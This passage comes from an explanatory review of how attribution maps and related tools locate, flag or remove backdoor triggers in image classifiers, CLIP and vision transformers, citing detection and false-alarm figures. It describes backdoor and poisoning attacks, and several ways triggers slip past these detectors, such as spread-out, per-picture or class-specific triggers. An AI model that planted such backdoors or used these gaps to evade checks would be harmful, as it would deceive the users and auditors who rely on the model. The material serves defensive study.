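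Combining forward and backward methods doesn't always save time, though. *Extremal Contours* uses gradients to adjust an outline until it encloses the area that matters. The outline settles after about 1,000 rounds, and the method took 8.6 seconds per picture, 87 times as long as integrated gradients on the same GPU.

### Queries or weights

Gradient methods need the weights, so someone who inspects a model through an online service can only get an attribution map by doing the extra computing that forward methods need.

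Forward methods can estimate a gradient from queries alone by changing one colour value at a time and recording the change in the score. A 224×224 picture has 150,528 colour values, so this takes 150,529 runs, including one for the original picture. A backward pass computes all 150,528 derivatives at once, which is why access to the weights saves so much computing.

Even occlusion can be slow through a service. At 484 queries per picture, 10,000 pictures need 4.84 million queries, which would take 5.6 days at ten queries per second. If the service returns only the label, occlusion can still find windows that change the label from "tench". But it can't detect a window that weakens the trigger without changing the label, so the choice of window size matters more.

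Some methods need internal access as well as many runs. Score-CAM, which Kanamugire and Djoumessi used, multiplies the picture by each feature map of a convolutional layer and uses the resulting scores to weight the maps. It computes no gradients, but it has to read the feature maps. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 has 512 feature maps, so one explanation takes 512 runs, or about 11 seconds at the speed Kanamugire and Djoumessi measured without a GPU.

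## Can attribution find a trigger that nobody knows about?

Attribution can find an unknown trigger if the analyst has a picture containing it and the trigger sits in one region. It can't show that a model is free of backdoors, because it only explains predictions on the pictures at hand. The experiments so far avoided this problem because the researchers stamped the test pictures themselves. Someone inspecting an unfamiliar model may face any of three tasks:

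| Task | What the analyst has | What attribution adds |
|---|---|---|
| Locating | a picture that contains a trigger | a region to look at |
| Flagging | a stream of pictures, a few of which may contain a trigger | a region to test in each picture |
| Auditing | the model and some clean pictures | very little on its own |

### Cutting out the suspicious region

One defence treats every picture as if it contained a trigger, so nobody has to decide which ones do. Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019), in *Februus*, built it around Grad-CAM:

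1. Compute the Grad-CAM map for the predicted label.
2. Cut out the region where the map exceeds a cut-off, and fill it with a neutral colour.
3. Repaint the hole with a generative model trained on clean, unlabelled pictures.
4. Classify the repaired picture.

The cut-off was chosen in advance to remove as much as possible while losing less than 2% accuracy on held-out pictures. The triggers were everyday objects such as a flower, a Post-it note and a flag on a shirt.

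| Pictures | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.25% | 90.8% | 90.2% |
| German traffic signs | 100% | 0% | 96.8% | 95.1% |
| Belgian traffic signs | 100% | 0.12% | 97.0% | 95.6% |
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 91.9% | 91.8% |

This result is much better than Ya and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 would suggest, since Grad-CAM's IoU there was about zero. The flower covered 64 pixels, compared with nine for their trigger, and the network was shallower, so its last grid may have been finer. The defence also doesn't need an exact outline, because if the region is too large, the generative model repaints some ordinary background along with the trigger, which does little harm. Without the repainting, cutting out regions lowered accuracy by as much as 10%.

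The defence was weaker against a trigger that worked only on certain people's faces. Doan and colleagues planted one for 50 of the 170 people in their face dataset, and the repair cut its success rate from 98% to 15%. One possible reason is that the network relied on both the face and the trigger, so Grad-CAM's map was split between them.

### Pasting the region onto other pictures

Flagging is harder than repairing, because every picture has a region that matters to the model's prediction. On a clean photograph of a dog, Grad-CAM may highlight the dog's face, and the map doesn't show whether that region is harmless or a trigger. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) distinguishes the two by pasting the region onto other pictures. A trigger should make the model give those pictures the trigger's label, while a dog's face pasted into the corner of a street scene usually won't make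 the model label the scene a dog.

Their procedure starts with Grad-CAM maps for the predicted label and for two other labels that parts of the picture suggest. Subtracting the other maps from the first helps to remove ordinary objects from the suspicious region. The program then pastes the region onto 100 clean pictures and counts how many take the suspicious label:

T(R) = (1/N) Σ 1[f((1 − R)·x_i + R·x′) = t]

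Here x′ is the suspicious picture, t is its predicted label, R is the region and x_i are the clean pictures. This is the attacker's stamping formula, except that the region Grad-CAM found replaces the trigger mask.

A large region could change labels just by covering the original object. To check for this, the program also pastes random noise in the same shape and records the network's confidence. If the network's confidence stays high with the noise but the real region changes most labels, the region's content is responsible. The program uses clean pictures to set a normal range and flags anything far outside it.

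The pasting step is a forward check, even though a backward method chose the region. Like occlusion, it changes pictures, runs the network and records the output, but it adds the suspected trigger instead of removing it. Pasting has an advantage when either half of a trigger is enough to activate the backdoor, because pasting one half onto a clean picture changes the label, while covering one half of the trigger has no effect. Occlusion has the advantage when the backdoor needs both halves, since covering one half changes the label but pasting one half does not. Both methods rule out a region that Grad-CAM highlighted only because it stands out.

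On a face-recognition network with a planted trigger, Chou and colleagues caught 365 of the 368 pictures that fooled the network and wrongly flagged one of 400 clean ones. On a backdoored traffic-sign detector, they caught 114 of 134 such pictures and wrongly flagged 19 of 145 clean ones. They think the difference is probably due to Grad-CAM's coarser grid on the sign detector, 12×12 cells instead of 16×16. A region that includes part of the stop sign along with the trigger is harder to interpret when pasted onto other pictures.

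Another test used an ImageNet network that nobody had tampered with and a patch designed to make it predict "toaster". The method caught 333 of the 338 images that fooled the network. This is useful for security, but an alarm therefore doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor.

### Unusual attributions

*MISA* (Kiourti, Li and colleagues, 2021) filters pictures before the pasting test. It computes an attribution map for each picture with DeepSHAP, a relative of DeepLIFT, and passes the map to a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which learns what maps of clean pictures look like and flags unusual ones. From each flagged picture, it extracts the pixels whose attribution is more than two standard deviations above the average and pastes them onto 100 clean pictures. If at least half of those pictures then get the suspicious label, MISA raises an alarm.

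Pasting the suspected region onto other pictures eliminates most of the false alarms. The SVM flagged about 99% of triggered pictures but also about 70% of clean ones, because the researchers set it to flag pictures readily. After pasting, the false-alarm rate fell to between 0.5% and 27%, depending on the dataset. When they left the SVM out on 23 traffic-sign networks, detection rose from 97.8% to 99.4% and false alarms rose from 12.7% to 19.1%. An unusual attribution map is therefore weak evidence of a trigger until someone tests the region on other pictures.

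Finding a region first seems to help, though. Kiourti and colleagues compared their method with STRIP, which blends the whole suspicious picture with clean ones and checks whether the label stays the same. When the trigger was fixed, STRIP caught 26% of triggered traffic signs, while their method caught 99%. Blending fades the trigger, whereas pasting the region onto clean pictures keeps it at full strength. The comparison isn't quite even, because at the settings they used, STRIP raised almost no false alarms and their method falsely flagged 19% of clean signs. But their method still did better overall when they varied the settings of both methods.

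They also tried Grad-CAM on one traffic-sign network with a square trigger, and detection fell from 100% to 71%. The Grad-CAM version had no SVM, but the SVM can only dismiss suspicious pictures, so its absence can't explain the drop. Grad-CAM's coarse map is a more likely cause. But this was a single network, and Doan and colleagues used Grad-CAM to stop every attack on the same dataset, so Grad-CAM's performance depends heavily on the trigger and the network.

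Averaged over its networks with fixed triggers, MISA caught 97% of triggered pictures and wrongly flagged 15.5% of clean ones. Triggered pictures are probably rare, so most of the pictures it flags would be clean. If 10 pictures in a stream of 10,000 contained a trigger, it would flag nearly all 10, along with about 1,550 clean pictures. Someone would have to check all the flagged pictures or accept losing them. An attacker who anticipates attribution maps can also make them less informative.

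### Triggers that have no location

Some triggers are spread across the image, so even a perfect attribution map can't narrow them down to one region. A colour filter changes every pixel, a blended trigger adds a faint pattern to the whole picture, and a warped trigger only shifts the existing pixels slightly.

Forward methods can miss a trigger that is spread across the whole picture because they remove either too little of it or too much. Suppose a faint pattern covers all 100 superpixels of a picture and the backdoor needs at least 70 of them. Feature ablation removes one superpixel at a time, so 99 remain and the score never drops. LIME removes about half of them in each sample, so the backdoor is almost always off and there are almost no samples with it on for comparison. Both maps are blank, although the pattern is the sole cause of the label. If the score instead rises gradually with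 the number of superpixels present, each one gets about a hundredth of the credit and the map is flat.

Kiourti and colleagues' results show the same problem for a backward method. The table gives the share of pictures their method flagged when it used attributions for the pixels alone, and when it could also use those for the network's inner layers.

| Trigger | Pixels only | Inner layers as well |
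|---|---|---|
| 3×3 patch | 94% | 99% |
| 8×8 patch | 74% | 94% |
| Scattered pixels | 68% | 98% |
| Instagram filter | 0.3% | 94% |
| Smooth pattern over the whole picture | 0% | 99% |
| None (false alarms) | 3% | 15% |

Pixel attributions missed almost every filter and smooth pattern. Attribution to inner layers worked because a filter that changes every pixel may still strongly activate a few learned features, which the program can copy into the network's processing of another picture. This method flags the picture but doesn't locate anything in it, and it raised five times as many false alarms.

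Triggers specific to each picture cause a different problem. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks in which a generator makes a new pattern for every picture, so a pattern taken from one won't work on another. An attribution method might locate such a pattern correctly, but pasting it onto other pictures would do nothing, so the poisoned picture would pass as clean. Many of these patterns are also invisible and cover the whole picture, like those Yang and colleagues could disable by restoring random pixels.

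The pasting test can also miss a trigger that works only on certain classes. In Doan and colleagues' face experiment, the trigger worked on 98% of pictures of the 50 chosen people and on at most 18% of pictures of the other 120. If the clean pictures showed all 170 people equally often, pasting a perfectly located trigger would change at most about 41% of the labels, which is below MISA's alarm level of 50%. The green star that Casper and colleagues planted works only on wallets, one of 1,000 classes, so the test would almost certainly miss it.

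### When there is no triggered picture

An analyst auditing a model may not have any picture that contains the trigger. On a clean photograph, the units that detect a yellow square are probably inactive, so no gradient passes through them. Occlusion removes parts of the photograph but doesn't add a yellow square unless the fill happens to match the trigger. Casper and colleagues point out that a tool that relies on a dataset can only reveal how a model responds to features in that dataset. They add that someone who already has the right pictures may learn as much by checking how the model labels them.

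Trigger reconstruction avoids this limit by creating the missing pattern, but it isn't reliable. Neural Cleanse, which Ya and colleagues used to find alternative triggers, can audit a model by searching for a small pattern that produces each label in turn. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the others, it is probably the attacker's target. This assumes that the real trigger is small. Doan and colleagues cite a reported limit of 6.25% of the picture for Neural Cleanse, compared with 25% for their own defence. Casper and colleagues tested nine methods that synthesise features, including a successor to Neural Cleanse called TABOR, on 12 triggers: four patches, four visual styles and four natural objects such as a fork. They showed the results to 1,000 people, who had to pick the real trigger from eight options. No single method led people to the right answer more than half the time,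 although guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. TABOR showed no convincing success, and no method generally worked for visual styles such as jaguar fur or wood grain.

Zhao and colleagues combined the two approaches. Their BayLIME is a version of LIME that starts from a prior estimate of each region's importance, which can come from a trigger reconstructed by Neural Cleanse. In a simplified case with one region, the result is a weighted average:

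β_new = [λ / (λ + αwn)]·μ + [αwn / (λ + αwn)]·β

Here μ is the prior estimate, β is the estimate from LIME's n new samples, w is the weight of each sample, and α measures how precise the samples are. The prior counts as λ samples. If λ is 100 and αwn is 300, the prior gets a quarter of the weight.

They compared the three methods by IoU on two backdoored traffic-sign networks:

| Backdoor | Neural Cleanse | LIME | BayLIME |
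|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| TrojanAttack | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

LIME did much better than Neural Cleanse, but its task was easier because it started from a picture containing the trigger. The scoring also relied on the trigger's true size, as Ya and colleagues' main rule does. BayLIME's gain over LIME was small. In the researchers' BadNets example, the reconstructed trigger didn't overlap the real one but was close to it, which may be why it was still a useful prior.

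### Backdoors in medical images

Researchers still use attribution maps to study backdoors. In *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks*, Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026) planted three triggers in networks that classify medical images. One changed every black background pixel in a brain scan from 0 to 1, which nobody would notice. Another warped the scan slightly, and the third was a pen mark on photographs of skin. The backdoors worked on 100%, 96% and 96% of test pictures respectively.

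The researchers compared three backward methods: plain gradients, guided Grad-CAM and input × gradient. They left out occlusion because it is computationally demanding and divides the picture into fixed regions. Here too, they scored each backward map with forward tests, running insertion and deletion on 25 pictures per trigger and changing 250 pixels at a time.

In the background-trigger example, the plain gradient highlighted the background, but guided Grad-CAM and input × gradient highlighted other regions. Input × gradient may have missed the background because its altered value is only 1, far below the values in most of the brain, so multiplying even a strong gradient by it would produce a faint attribution.

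For this trigger, the deletion test replaced deleted pixels with black, which returned each background pixel to its clean value. The network's confidence fell only late in the test. Nikulins and colleagues conclude that part of the background is enough to keep the backdoor working. The same redundancy can cause occlusion to miss a trigger.

For the warped scans, the insertion and deletion curves were noisy and unstable. The warp affects the same pixels that show the brain, so deleting them removes the evidence for both labels. The pen marks were much easier to locate, and the printed heatmaps clearly highlight them. The deletion curves for the pen marks are weaker evidence, because the fill was white and the network labelled an all-white picture malignant with 100% confidence. Deleting every pixel would bring back the attacker's label, however good the map was. The researchers also chose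 each fill because it gave the best results, which makes the scores look better than an analyst who didn't know the best fill could expect.

One of their examples seems to show attribution helping with an audit. On a tumour scan without the trigger, the plain gradient still marked part of the background, and the researchers took this as a sign that the network was checking for the trigger. This is possible in principle, because a gradient measures the response to a very slight change and this trigger is a very slight change, so the gradient may pick up the network's response to it even on a clean scan. This is unlikely with the yellow square, which looks very different from the hay it covers. But gradients are noisy, and the researchers didn't show the same scan on a network without a backdoor, where the gradient might also have marked the background.

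### CLIP and vision transformers

Recent work on newer models relies much less on attribution. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) audits versions of CLIP that an outside company has adapted to a customer's task. The company trains only a small added network and leaves CLIP's image and text encoders unchanged, so methods that inspect the encoders find nothing wrong. CLIP-Inspector instead reconstructs a trigger by searching, for each of 50 candidate labels, for a faint pattern across the whole image that makes the model assign that label to 1,000 unrelated photographs. If one label is unusually easy to produce, it reports a backdoor.

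The program was right about 47 of 50 models. The design suggests that 40 of these had backdoors, in which case always answering "backdoored" would have been right 40 times. A more informative figure is the chance that the program scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, which was 0.973. For an adapted version of Neural Cleanse it was 0.495, no better than chance, presumably because Neural Cleanse looks for a small patch. Jindal and colleagues use gradients to build a pattern rather than to explain a prediction. They also included the attacker's label among the 50 candidates, so an auditor of a model with 1,000 classes would have to search many more.

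For flagging pictures, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DetectViT*, use the attention weights that a vision transformer computes anyway. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head divides its attention among the patches of the picture. On clean pictures, the heads usually look at different places. A patch trigger draws nearly all of them to the same spot, which the program measures by how similar their weights are. A blended trigger affects the heads unevenly, so some concentrate on a few patches while others spread out. To measure this, the program computes the entropy of each head's weights a_i,

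H = −Σ a_i log a_i

and checks how much it varies between heads. The entropy is low for a head that concentrates on a few patches and high for one that spreads its attention widely.

The program sets its alarm levels three standard deviations above the average for 128 ordinary pictures. It caught between 91% and 100% of triggered pictures in the four main attacks and raised false alarms on 0.2% to 5.9% of clean ones. The false-alarm rate depends on the ordinary pictures used to set the levels. For one attack on CLIP, it was 0.17% with photographs of wildlife and 8.5% with photographs of food.

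These weights form a map of the picture, but not an attribution map, because they stay the same whichever label the analyst asks about. They also don't show that the encoder has a backdoor. In one of the attacks, the backdoor is in the final classification layer and the encoder is untouched, yet the trigger still attracts unusual attention. Huang and colleagues also compared their method with two forward tests. One manipulates patches and checks whether the label changes, and the other gradually masks the picture and tracks the network's internal representation. The patch method detected 91% of triggered pictures in one attack on a transformer, but wrongly flagged 18% of clean ones.

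Defenders can also look for triggered pictures before training. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found that poisoned pictures have unusually few close neighbours in CLIP's internal representation. One of their scores divides a picture's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour by each neighbour's distance to its own k-th nearest neighbour, and averages the results. A score well above 1 means that the picture is more isolated than those around it. Their method needs no attribution maps and can screen a million-scale dataset in 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs. It also revealed a backdoor in the public dataset CC3M that nobody had planted deliberately. A popular open-source model had already learned it. The score identifies suspicious pictures but not the pattern they share, so attribution could still help locate the trigger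 in them.
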